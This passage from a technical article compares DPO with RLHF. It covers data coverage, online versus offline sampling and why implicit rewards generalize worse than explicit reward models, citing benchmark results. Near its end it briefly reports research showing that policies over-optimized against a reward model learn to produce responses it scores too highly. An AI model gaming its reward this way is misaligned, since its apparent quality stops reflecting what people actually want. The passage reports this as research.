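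*The Importance of Online Data* attributes the gap to coverage, meaning how fully the comparisons include the responses the trained policy may produce. RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples, while the DPO loss restrains the policy only through the responses in the dataset.

Suppose the reference model splits nearly all its probability equally between responses A and B, and produces C once in a million tries. A and B have a true reward of 0, C has a reward of −5, and β is 0.1. A dataset sampled from the reference model will almost certainly not contain C. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 fits the comparisons between A and B exactly as well as the reference model does, so both have the same DPO loss on that dataset. On responses drawn from the reference model, the policy's implicit reward is typically off by only about 0.01. But the policy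 produces C one time in ten, which lowers its average reward to −0.5.

Under RLHF, the policy would generate C during training and receive a penalty of 0.1 × log(100,000), or about 1.15, each time. Training would make C rare again unless the reward model scored it well above A and B.

The paper turns this into a bound. If every explicit reward lies between −R and R, no policy can have an average reward more than 2R above the reference model's. The reference model pays no penalty, so the best policy's penalty can't exceed 2R, which means that its KL divergence is at most 2R/β. If the average squared error of the reward on the reference model's responses is ε, the loss in true performance is then at most proportional to

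$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon},\qquad C=\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

The maximum covers only policies within that KL divergence for RLHF, but all policies for DPO. C for DPO is therefore one divided by the smallest probability that the reference model gives to any response. That is a million in the example and vastly larger for a real language model.

The argument depends on the reward model as well as the sampling. In the example, a reward model that mistakenly scored C about 1.16 points above A and B would give RLHF the same policy, with C at 10%. The paper concedes that RLHF also fails if the reward model can give an unseen response an unlimited score. It rules this out because developers routinely clip or rescale explicit rewards, while nothing comparable limits DPO's log-ratio. Even with R = 1 and β = 0.1, the KL divergence could be as large as 20, which allows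 a policy that always gives a response the reference model would produce about twice in a billion tries.

Xu and colleagues make a related claim that every policy RLHF can find also minimizes the DPO loss, but that RLHF cannot find every policy that does so. Their counterexample works only if the reference model gives some response a probability of exactly zero. A language model gives every response some probability, so every policy that minimizes the DPO loss is also optimal for some reward that fits the comparisons equally well. With an unrestricted reward model, RLHF and DPO therefore have the same set of possible solutions.

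A response missing from the data doesn't always cause trouble, either. *The Importance of Online Data* considers a network whose features tie responses together, so that B's log-probability is always midway between those of A and C. Suppose all three start equally likely, β is 1, and people compare only A and B, preferring B 73% of the time. DPO then gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.090, 0.245 and 0.665. Both judged responses have become less likely, and C, which nobody judged, has become twice as likely. If C is better than B by as much as B is better than A, this is the right policy. So the data must cover the features that determine quality, and there may be far fewer of these than there are responses.

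The paper's remedy, hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), adds fresh samples without adding a reward model. It trains on the original comparisons with the DPO loss. At each step it also generates new, unlabeled responses, which it uses only to estimate the KL penalty.

| Model and task | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, Reddit summaries | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
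| | KL divergence from the reference model | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, Reddit summaries | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL divergence from the reference model | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, general chat | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 | 28.4% | 30.7% |

This comparison is within the top row of the table, and it shows that fresh samples can help even when the only reward is implicit. HyPO's summaries still won less often than PPO's had in earlier work, so better control of the penalty explains at most part of the gap.

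### The order of the data

Tang and colleagues tested the effect of coverage directly. They saved every pair that an online run had generated, together with the preference model's labels, shuffled the pairs and trained a new policy on them offline, so that it had the same coverage as the online policy. The new policy did little better than one from ordinary offline training, except on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on pairs of answers.

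Higher-quality responses didn't help either. When both responses in every pair came from the finished online policy, the offline policy barely improved on its starting point. Drawing at least one response from the starting policy worked much better. Shuffling the data slightly did no harm. A policy seems to learn most from responses close to those it currently produces, so the same pair can be useful at one stage of training and nearly useless at another.

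Part of this result may be specific to IPO, whose objective depends on the competing responses in the data. In an online run, those responses improve along with the policy, so shuffling the data changes the objective as well as the order of the training examples. When the researchers instead trained the policy to imitate the better response in each pair, shuffled data worked about as well as online data. Larger policies also learned more from the shuffled data on two of the three tasks tested with different model sizes. Coverage could therefore explain more of the gap in large models than it did in this 770-million-parameter one.

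### The same optimizer, data and starting point

Swamy and colleagues designed experiments in which the assumptions of their equivalence theorems nearly held. They used Pythia models with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, fine-tuned to summarize Reddit posts. They trained one copy of the fine-tuned checkpoint with DPO and another as a reward model with one extra linear layer, using the same roughly 93,000 comparisons for both.

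For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries of each post. The reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new pair. The researchers trained on these pairs with the DPO loss, using the same settings and number of steps as for the original comparisons. Both versions used DPO, which removed the differences between PPO and DPO that complicate other studies. The researchers repeated each training run with three random seeds, and GPT-4o judged summaries of 600 test posts.

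The online policies won 10 to 12 percentage points more often, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers trained on smaller fractions of the data. The researchers also started from the finished DPO policy, generated and ranked new summaries, and trained again. This improved the policy more than a second pass over the original comparisons did, although it used no new human judgments.

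The policy generated its summaries in one batch before training began, which Lanchantin and colleagues call offline rather than online. The gap must therefore come from the reward model's labels or from the change of responses, not from refreshing the samples during training. The original comparisons used summaries from many policies, while the new ones used summaries from the policy about to train on them.

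### Five explanations and their tests

Tang and colleagues conclude that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves. Swamy and colleagues, who worked through the available explanations of the gap, object that this doesn't explain how the samples help. A reward model trained on the old data labels these samples, so it isn't clear what the policy learns from them.

They accept that weak regularization contributes to the difference in results, but doubt that it fully explains it. Both sides of their experiment used the same regularizer, HyPO's explicit penalty didn't eliminate the difference, and SimPO performs well without a reference model.

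Perhaps the extra samples make the optimization easier, just as filling in a few more digits of a Sudoku makes the solution quicker to find, even when the given digits already determine it. The researchers tested this by adding prompts from the fine-tuning data, which nearly tripled the number of new pairs but barely changed the win rate.

Another possibility is that reward models make better use of varied data. The researchers built a narrow dataset of summary pairs written only by the fine-tuned model, and GPT-4o chose the winner of each pair. Training on the reward model's rankings still improved the finished DPO policy, so varied data isn't necessary for a gain.

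Another result from the same test deserves more attention than the paper gives it. When training started from the fine-tuned model, the reward model's rankings gave about the same win rate as ordinary DPO. According to the paper, this is unsurprising because the reward model was only relabeling the same kind of summaries. But the advantage disappeared even though the reward model was still used, which suggests that much of the original gap came from training on the policy's own responses. The evidence is limited because GPT-4o both labeled the data and judged the results.

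The fifth explanation is that reward models score unfamiliar responses more accurately than policies do. The researchers compared three kinds of reward built on the same network: an explicit reward for the whole summary, the sum of the policy's log-probabilities for each token, and DPO's implicit reward. The explicit reward predicted held-out human choices best, and DPO's implicit reward did worst. The researchers then used each reward to pick the best of N summaries from the fine-tuned model or the DPO policy. As N grew, the win rates of the chosen summaries put the three rewards in the same order.

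Even the implicit reward improved the DPO policy's output when it was used to pick among that policy's own summaries, though the explicit reward picked better ones. The result supports the explanation but leaves open why the explicit reward was already more accurate on familiar data, since both rewards came from copies of the same network trained on the same comparisons.

### A reward may be simpler to learn than a policy

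Swamy and colleagues propose that this difference arises because judging whether a response is good is often simpler than producing a good one. In a maze, a reward model only has to check whether a route reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but a policy has to choose the right turn at every point. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, even when they are large enough to express complicated ones.

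On this account, RLHF first finds a simple reward that fits the comparisons and then finds the optimal policy for that reward. In effect, it searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO searches among all policies. Under assumptions like those of their earlier theorems, the researchers prove that the two methods would again agree if DPO could restrict its search in the same way.

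Several observations fit. In summarization, a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of N summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one did no better, as one would expect if judging summaries is fairly simple. The account also predicts that the advantage should vanish when judging is as hard as writing. The researchers tested this in two ways:

- They shortened the summaries to two words, which leaves the policy almost nothing to plan. Training on the reward model's rankings then improved the DPO policy's win rate by about 1 percentage point at most.
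- They scored summaries by ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a human-written summary appears in the same order. To judge by this standard, a model would have to know the human summary of each post, and could then simply write it out. The reward model's rankings gave no improvement, although an extra pass of ordinary DPO gave a slight one.

The ROUGE-L test is the weaker of the two. A reward model has no access to the human summary of a new post, so its rankings may have been poor, and under most explanations, poor rankings wouldn't help. Two-word summaries also leave less room for any improvement.

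Tang and colleagues' shuffled data is harder to explain on this account, because it carried the judgments of a separate preference model and still gave poor results. If the gain came only from learning a simple reward, the order of the pairs shouldn't have mattered so much. Razin and colleagues also dispute that the gap arises because judging is easier than generating. The account does explain how sampling can help without adding human information. The gain would come from fitting a simpler function to the comparisons, and sampling would only convert that function into a policy.

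### How fresh the samples have to be

In 2025, Lanchantin and colleagues tested the effect of fresh samples on a much stronger model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They trained it on user requests, with an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model scoring the responses, and separately on math problems, with a program checking the answers. In the offline run, the starting model generated all the responses. In the online runs, the current policy always generated them, and the "semi-online" runs updated the generating model only every so many steps.

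| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted, GPT-4 judge | Arena-Hard, GPT-4o judge | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.3% | 27.8 | 47.4% |
| Offline DPO | 53.2% | 38.2 | 53.7% |
| DPO, updated every 100 steps | not reported | not reported | 58.9% |
| DPO, updated every 10 steps | 81.6% | 43.0 | 57.2% |
| DPO, updated every 5 steps | 78.7% | 49.8 | not tested |
| Online DPO | 83.1% | 50.4 | 58.7% |
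| GRPO | 75.2% | 54.3 | 58.1% |

These comparisons all fall within the bottom row of the table, since even the offline run used the reward model or the answer checker. An explicit source of scores was therefore not enough, and newer samples produced large further gains. But these samples didn't have to come from the latest policy. In math, samples up to 100 steps old worked as well as new ones, which agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that a little shuffling does no harm. On user requests, a delay of 100 steps made training too unstable.

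The gap on user requests may overstate the value of fresh samples. Training ran for 1,500 steps on only 1,000 prompts, or about 47 passes. The online policy generated new responses on each pass, while the offline one presumably saw the same pairs each time, so the online run also had far more distinct pairs to learn from. The math training drew on a pool of more than 250,000 problems, so repetition should matter less, and the gap between offline and online DPO was only 5 points. But the math runs don't bear on the puzzle, because the checker labels each new answer accurately.

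The near tie between online DPO and GRPO also suggests that the loss itself isn't what holds ordinary DPO back in these tasks. Both methods used the same scores and trained on fresh responses, but online DPO used DPO's loss and GRPO used a policy-gradient loss like PPO's. Xu and colleagues' failures with iterative DPO on code may therefore be partly due to their setup. Lanchantin and colleagues also saw DPO runs suddenly diverge, and reduced the problem by changing an optimizer setting.

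### What online DPO keeps from RLHF

Online DPO uses the same loss as ordinary DPO but has more in common with RLHF. As these researchers ran it, it has a separate reward model, the policy learns from its own outputs, and the reward model remains available afterwards. It restores the three features of RLHF that DPO had dropped, but leaves out PPO and its value function.

Online DPO's success supports Rafailov and colleagues' algebra. If the log-ratio loss had a different objective from RLHF's, we would expect online DPO to fall behind GRPO when both get the same scores, and on these benchmarks it doesn't. Shi and colleagues proved that it can fall behind in theory when the policy network is too limited. But the benchmark results also count against treating the reward model and the sampling as unnecessary. Someone who believes that only the computation changes can still say that sampling is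 a means of reaching the optimum, but would have to add that training on fixed comparisons often doesn't reach it in practice.

Some versions of online DPO have people or another language model judge the new pairs. These versions need no reward model, but every label adds new information, so a gain over ordinary DPO no longer shows that DPO missed information in the original comparisons.

Online training also loses much of DPO's simplicity. In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues describe it as a popular alternative to RLHF whose main drawback is the computation needed to generate several responses to every prompt, score them and train on the results. Their method estimates which prompts will yield pairs that the current policy hasn't learned, and generates responses only for those. On models with up to 8 billion parameters, it cut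 computation to about a third without making the results worse.

Many developers still train on fixed comparisons. Lambert reports that around the release of Tülu 3 in late 2024, the accepted practice was to include some responses from the model being trained. A year later, the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took every chosen response from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and every rejected one from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model. They reasoned that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than which model wrote the responses. Tang and colleagues had found that a large difference helped little when both responses were far from what the model being trained would write, but they tested much smaller models and a different loss. Lambert still advises most practitioners to start with direct methods on synthetic comparisons, because they are simple and perform well for their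 cost.

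## How well the implicit reward judges answers it has not seen

Swamy and colleagues found that an explicit reward predicted held-out human choices better than an implicit reward trained on the same comparisons. The theory behind DPO doesn't predict this difference, but it also doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the right reward from a limited set of comparisons. The result matters for the claim that DPO trains a reward model, because reward models are mainly used to score responses that nobody has judged.

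The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Guessing gives 50%. The implicit reward omits a term that depends only on the prompt, but this doesn't affect accuracy because the term is the same for both responses in a pair.

### The accuracy gap

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison in *RewardBench*, a benchmark for reward models. They tested more than 80 models on pairs in which one response was better for a clear reason, such as a bug in the other response's code. They also used test sets from older preference datasets, whose labels record people's choices. The table shows the accuracy of two models trained with DPO and two explicit reward models.

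| Model | Type of reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 2 70B | Implicit | 97.5% | 60.5% | 83.9% | 74.1% | 52.8% |
| Zephyr 7B β | Implicit | 95.3% | 62.7% | 61.0% | 77.9% | 52.2% |
| Starling 34B | Explicit | 96.9% | 57.2% | 88.2% | 88.5% | 71.4% |
| RM-Mistral 7B | Explicit | 96.9% | 58.1% | 87.1% | 77.0% | 75.3% |

The DPO models did well on chat but scored close to chance on the older test sets. The models in the benchmark differ in size, starting network and training data, so the type of reward may not be the cause. Some explicit reward models had trained on data from the same sources as the older test sets, but Lambert and colleagues note that the Starling models scored well without training on such data.

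A controlled comparison followed later in 2024. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained both kinds of reward from the same starting models on the same comparisons. They used three preference datasets in turn, and tested each reward on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The averages over the three training sets are:

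| Starting model | Same dataset, implicit | Same dataset, explicit | Other datasets, implicit | Other datasets, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 73.4% | 74.5% | 60.3% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 78.8% | 77.8% | 66.1% | 67.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 77.8% | 77.6% | 64.1% | 67.3% |

The implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on data like their training data. On other datasets, the explicit reward was more accurate in over 90% of the experiments, by about 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most.

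The other datasets differ from the training data in both prompts and responses, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. In one test they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. In another they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had a different model write the responses. The explicit reward did better than the implicit one in both tests.

The implicit reward was sometimes more accurate than the explicit reward on answers it had not seen. When Gemma 2B was trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, its implicit reward scored 73.6% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs, compared with 62.0% for its explicit reward. When it was trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward scored 71.7% and the explicit reward 83.0%.

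A difference of a few percentage points in a reward's accuracy can affect the policy trained with it. Lin and colleagues used a DPO-trained Gemma 2B to generate eight responses to each prompt in a new set. They picked the best and worst responses with either the explicit or the implicit reward, then trained the policy on that pair with the DPO loss. After two rounds, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval had risen from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

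A DPO policy can improve here even when its own implicit reward provides the new labels, because the higher-scoring response is always marked as preferred. These labels are more one-sided than the reward itself, so training on them moves the policy further in the direction it has already moved.

### One network with two ways to read out a reward

The gap is puzzling because the two rewards differ only in how they are computed from the network's output. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the gap in that difference.

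A language model turns any text into a list of numbers called a hidden representation, written $h$. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the prompt and complete response by a single list of weights $u$:

$$r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(x,y)=\langle u,\,h_{x,y}\rangle$$

An implicit reward uses the part of the network that predicts words, which is a matrix with one row of weights for every token in the vocabulary. At each position, the model multiplies the representation of the text so far by every row, and softmax converts the results to probabilities. The implicit reward is calculated from these probabilities.

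To see what each kind of reward learns, Razin and colleagues calculated how one training step on a comparison $(x,y_w,y_l)$ changes the reward of some other response $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$. They simplified the problem by assuming that training changes only the last layer and leaves the hidden representations alone. For an explicit reward, the change is approximately

$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{explicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx \eta\,g\,\big\langle h_{\bar x,\bar y},\;h_{x,y_w}-h_{x,y_l}\big\rangle$$

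Here η is the learning rate and $g$ is the weight the loss gives the pair. The new response gains reward if its representation is more like the chosen response's than the rejected one's. Its words matter only through the representation, so a response with entirely different words can still gain reward.

For an implicit reward, the words also matter directly. When every response is a single token, the change is approximately

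$$\Delta r_{\mathrm{implicit}}(\bar x,\bar y)\approx \eta\,g\,\beta^2\,\langle h_{\bar x},h_x\rangle\,\Big(\mathbf 1[\bar y=y_w]-\mathbf 1[\bar y=y_l]-\pi(y_w\mid\bar x)+\pi(y_l\mid\bar x)\Big)$$

where $\mathbf 1[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 otherwise. Suppose a model answers a question with "yes", "sure", "no" or "never", with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and a person prefers "yes" to "no". The expression in large brackets then has these values:

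| Response | yes | sure | no | never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in implicit reward | +0.8 | −0.2 | −1.2 | −0.2 |

Raising the probability of "yes" lowers the implicit reward of "sure", even though they mean the same thing, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The reward of "never" falls by exactly as much, so the training step gives no information about whether "sure" is better than "never". The same step would raise an explicit reward for "sure" and lower it for "never", provided that their representations resemble those of "yes" and "no".

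With longer responses, a similar term appears for every combination of a token in the new response and a token in the training pair. When the two tokens match, the term works as it does in an explicit reward and raises the reward of responses that resemble the chosen one. When they differ, it can lower their reward, especially if each token would have been likely in the other's place. This is often true of synonyms, so a paraphrase of a good answer can lose reward.

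### A theorem about unfamiliar words

Razin and colleagues turn this into a formal result, their Theorem 2. It makes several restrictive assumptions:

- Training changes only the last layer, as before.
- Every response in the training and test sets is one token long.
- Each kind of reward is able to rank every training pair correctly.
- The learning rate is small, and the reference model is the model at the start of training.
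- None of the test responses appears anywhere in the training set, though the prompts may.

Under these conditions, both rewards eventually fit the training data perfectly, but the implicit reward's test accuracy stays at exactly 50% throughout training. The explicit reward eventually ranks correctly every test pair that a particular separator ranks correctly. This separator is the smallest weight vector that scores every chosen training response at least 1 point above its rejected partner.

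The proof for the implicit reward follows from the example. Training on a pair changes only the matrix rows for its two tokens, so the rows for tokens outside the training set never change. The softmax raises or lowers the log-probabilities of all these tokens by the same amount. Their implicit rewards all start at zero, so they stay equal to one another.

The theorem guarantees little about the explicit reward if the representations don't reflect what people care about, because the separator may then rank new pairs badly. The result also makes implicit rewards look weaker than they are in practice. Most long responses share many tokens with the training data, and DPO normally trains the whole network, which can apply what it learns about one word to another. Razin and colleagues note that training the whole network adds terms to their formulas that are hard to interpret. They also cite a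 proof that, under similar conditions, implicit rewards can generalize well to new prompts if the responses are the same as in training.

### Paraphrases, translations and new subjects

Experiments are therefore needed to test whether the effect survives when the whole network trains. In the simplest one, Razin and colleagues trained four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to prefer agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it. The chosen responses were phrases such as "A truthful reply is yes", and the rejected ones were phrases such as "My judgement: no". Both kinds of reward ranked these phrases perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers replaced the phrases with paraphrases, the explicit rewards stayed 100% accurate, but the accuracy of the implicit rewards fell to about 2%.

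An accuracy of 2% is far worse than guessing, so something learned in training made the implicit rewards rank the wrong responses higher. The cause may be the word "My". Both paraphrases of agreement began with "My response would be". In training, half of the rejected phrases began with "My judgement", and no chosen phrase began with "My". Training would therefore have made "My" a less likely first word, which lowers the implicit reward of any response that starts with it. This fits the claim that implicit rewards depend on particular tokens. But there were only two paraphrases of agreement and two of disagreement, so the 2% figure probably depends heavily on the choice of phrases.

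The main experiments used ordinary preference data and six models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, each with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward on 2,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, then tested them on held-out pairs, on the same pairs after GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated the responses, and on math and code. They repeated the experiment with 1,000 comparisons from RewardMATH, a dataset of correct and incorrect solutions to math problems.

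| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback, held out | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| | Paraphrased | 68.7% | 57.9% |
| | Translated into French | 64.5% | 61.6% |
| | Translated into Spanish | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| | RewardBench math | 51.3% | 73.7% |
| | RewardMATH | 59.4% | 59.3% |
| | RewardBench code | 75.4% | 83.0% |
| RewardMATH | RewardMATH, held out | 97.1% | 97.2% |
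| | RewardBench math | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| | RewardBench code | 60.4% | 74.0% |
| | UltraFeedback, held out | 48.7% | 47.5% |

The explicit reward was more accurate in every test that changed the wording but kept the same subject, while the implicit reward did as well or better in most tests that changed the subject. The researchers offer an explanation only for the first result, and leave open why implicit rewards sometimes do better on new subjects.

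The explicit reward's advantage of nearly 11 points on held-out UltraFeedback pairs is much larger than any Lin and colleagues found on familiar data. Razin and colleagues suggest that even new examples from the same dataset differ mildly in wording from the training examples. The amount of training data may also matter. Lin and colleagues trained on roughly 100,000 UltraFeedback samples, which would leave far fewer words and phrases unfamiliar. Shi and colleagues' tests with GPT-2-large support this, since the explicit reward's advantage grew as the number of comparisons fell.

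The two studies' results also differ on reasoning. After training on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward's accuracy on RewardBench's math and code pairs was roughly similar in both studies, above 70%. The explicit reward did much better in Lin and colleagues' test than in Razin and colleagues', where it was barely better than guessing on math. An explicit reward trained on only 2,000 chat comparisons may not have learned anything useful about math, so the implicit reward's advantage on new subjects might disappear with more data.

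The 98.8% result on RewardBench math also needs some caution. In those pairs, the correct answer is a reference solution and the incorrect one comes from a language model, so a reward could score well by recognizing the style of reference solutions without checking the mathematics. Small models trained on 1,000 comparisons seem more likely to have learned a style than to have learned to judge proofs almost perfectly.

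Razin and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the gap. Both kinds of reward fitted the training data with over 99% accuracy, so poor fit was not the cause. Changing the learning rate or β made little difference. The gap also changed little when they removed the reference model from the implicit reward, or when they let the explicit reward use the representations at every position in the response instead of only the last.

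They also asked the model whether a response was good and used the probability of "Yes" as the reward. This reward comes from the same word-predicting layer as the implicit reward, but it behaved like the explicit one, with 71.4% accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and 66.6% on reworded ones. The implicit reward's problem therefore seems to come from scoring a response by the probabilities of its own words, not from using word probabilities in general.

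### Does the implicit reward have to learn to write?

Swamy and colleagues instead attribute the gap to judging being simpler than writing, so that a reward built into a policy needs more data.

Razin and colleagues reply that an implicit reward can judge answers perfectly even if its policy almost never writes a correct one. Suppose a reference model solves a problem once in a million tries. A policy that doubles the probability of every correct solution and makes every incorrect one very slightly less likely gives correct solutions a positive implicit reward and incorrect ones a negative reward. The implicit reward therefore ranks every correct solution above every incorrect one, but the policy still solves the problem only twice in a million tries. More generally, Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit reward can score every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one while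 the total probability of correct responses rises by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

The researchers tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. A proposed route is easy to check by looking at each connection, but computer scientists know of no fast way to find one in a large network. The researchers generated 1,000 training networks and 200 test networks, each with ten points, and for each they paired a valid route with an invalid one. They trained both kinds of reward from Pythia 1B.

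| | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training networks | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on new networks | 98.0% | 99.3% |
| Valid routes generated | not applicable | 0 |

The implicit reward was slightly better than the explicit one at judging answers, although its policy produced no valid routes for any of the networks, including those it had trained on.

This result refutes the claim that an implicit reward can judge only as well as its policy can write. It bears less directly on Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis, which is mainly about how much data each method needs. However, 1,000 comparisons were enough for both kinds of reward, so an implicit reward does not always need more data when writing is hard.

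But the task suits an implicit reward unusually well. Every route uses the same ten tokens, so the test contains no unfamiliar ones. A policy can also judge a route one step at a time, without planning ahead, by giving a lower probability to any point that isn't connected to the previous one. A policy that is optimal for a strong reward would have to plan, because it would need to distinguish partial routes that can still become valid cycles from those that can't. Swamy and colleagues are concerned with finding that kind of policy, but ranking finished routes doesn't require one.

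Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between judging and generating may help explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but say it doesn't explain why explicit rewards are more accurate. Their own account may also help explain the difference between policies, since a DPO policy that depends too much on particular words may write worse answers.

One of Swamy and colleagues' results is some evidence against the explanation based on words. With two-word summaries, a reward model's rankings barely improved their DPO policy, even though very short responses are close to the setting of Theorem 2, where an explicit reward should have its largest advantage. The result isn't decisive, because they measured the quality of the policies rather than the accuracy of the rewards, and two-word summaries may mostly reuse words from the training data. A better test would measure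 the accuracy of both rewards on short summaries, with and without unfamiliar words.

The two explanations are also compatible. A network that has to learn about each word partly separately has a more complicated function to learn, which could be one reason why judging through a policy takes more data.

*Empirical Studies on the Limitations of Direct Preference Optimization*, a 2025 workshop paper from the machine learning conference ICML, agrees with Swamy and colleagues on the difficulty of generation. It reports that the DPO objective needs a larger model to fit it well, and that learning is inefficient because the vocabulary is large and most tokens are rare. Limited model capacity can't explain Razin and colleagues' results, since both kinds of reward fitted their small training sets. It could matter more with large datasets, where a network can't memorize every comparison.

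The paper proposes removing the softmax, so that the reward depends on the raw scores of the tokens before they become probabilities. In the earlier example, this would stop "sure" from losing reward when "yes" gains it. It would not by itself raise the reward for "sure" relative to "never", because the rows for those two words would still not change. Without the softmax, the reward is not the log-ratio of two policies, so the proof that the policy is optimal for its reward no longer applies.

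### Implicit rewards at work

Developers can use any DPO-trained model as a scorer if they have its reference model. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested how well such scorers adapt to what a user asks for. They collected sets of four responses in different styles and paired each one with a prompt that only that response suited. For example, a short formal definition of armed robbery suited a request for a legal definition, while a long casual one suited a workshop for teenagers. Language models wrote all the text.

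Two of the models Zhou and Li tested came from the Tülu 3 project and started from the same network, Llama 3.1 8B. The explicit reward model ranked 62.7% of pairs correctly and the DPO model 55.4%. When picking the best of four responses, where guessing gives 25%, the explicit model was right 39.3% of the time and the DPO model 31.1%. Zhou and Li used models released by others, so the two may differ in more than the type of reward. But the gap is in the same direction as in the controlled studies. Even the best explicit reward model of similar size ranked only 70.0% of pairs correctly.

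Implicit rewards have been more attractive for judging parts of a response. A reward model that scores each step of a solution can identify where a policy went wrong, but training one usually requires people to label the steps. An implicit reward already gives each token a score, and these add up to a score for each step. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) describes the token scores as a dense reward that can stand in for an explicit one without extra labels.

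*Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) applied the idea to math. Its method trains a log-ratio reward to predict only whether the final answer is correct, then uses that reward to score each step. On the MATH benchmark, it outperformed the methods it was compared with and took far fewer resources to develop. Adding step labels from an existing dataset did not improve it further.

Such scores rank solutions, but they are poor estimates of the chance that a solution is correct. If the reference model answers a problem correctly half the time, a policy can at most double that rate. The implicit reward therefore can't average more than β log 2 over the reference model's correct answers. At β = 0.1 that is 0.07, which the logistic function converts to a probability of only 52%.

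PRIME (process reinforcement through implicit rewards), which Cui and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses these step scores during reinforcement learning. An automatic checker marks each final answer, and PRIME derives step rewards from the marks as training proceeds, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024). Another survey, *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), explains that earlier work had used implicit rewards only to evaluate finished models, while PRIME uses every token's score to update the policy. Because the checker keeps marking the policy's latest answers, PRIME may avoid the errors that unfamiliar wording causes in an implicit reward trained once on fixed data.

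PRIME needs outcomes that are simply right or wrong. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) avoids this restriction for agents that take many actions to complete a task. It compares two attempts at the same task with a DPO-style loss, using a recent version of the agent as the reference model, and rewards each action by its log-ratio. The method keeps DPO's formula for the reward but, like RLHF, uses a reward model separate from the agent's policy.

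Scores for individual steps are less reliable than scores for whole responses, because the training loss depends only on the sum over the response. If a two-step solution should score 2, the steps could score 1 and 1, or 5 and −3, without changing the loss on that solution. Enough different solutions that share steps would rule out the wrong splits, but real datasets are too small for that.

*Se-DPO* (2026) presents a variant of DPO that gives some tokens more credit than others, and provides evidence that this credit is unstable during training. In one run, only 33.6% of the tokens in the top fifth for credit early in training were still there at the end, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

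Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, keep the log-ratio but train it directly on partial solutions. At each point in a solution, they average the log-ratio over the tokens so far and train that average to predict whether the final answer will be correct. A correct start gets a low target when the solution later fails, but over many solutions the score should reflect how often such a start leads to success. A step's score is the change it makes to the running total.

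This method was compared with two earlier implicit rewards, all built on Qwen3 0.6B. ProcessBench tests whether a reward can find the first error in a solution, and its F1 score balances missed errors against false alarms.

| Implicit reward | ProcessBench, average F1 | Accuracy when picking the best of several solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with DPO | 27.8 | 25.1% |
| Trained on final answers only | 25.4 | 26.3% |
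| Trained on partial solutions | 39.1 | 28.1% |

The new training improved the judgment of steps much more than that of whole solutions, as one would expect if the old loss constrained only the total. It also helped the policy trained with GRPO, whose average score on reasoning problems was 14.0 with the DPO-trained reward and 16.3 with the reward trained on partial solutions. Gao and colleagues conclude that an implicit reward works better when its training matches its intended use, and that the log-ratio itself is not the problem.

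## Over-optimization, inspection and reuse without a separate reward model

Researchers often blame the reward model when RLHF goes wrong. It only approximates what people want, and a policy trained against it for long enough learns to produce responses that the reward model scores too highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this over-optimization by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained a second reward model on the gold model's labels, optimized against it and tracked the gold score. Past a certain point, more optimization lowered the gold score, and the effect changed smoothly with the size of the second reward model.

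Experiments from 2024 show that DPO still leads to over-optimization, even though it has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit.

### Quality against distance from the reference model

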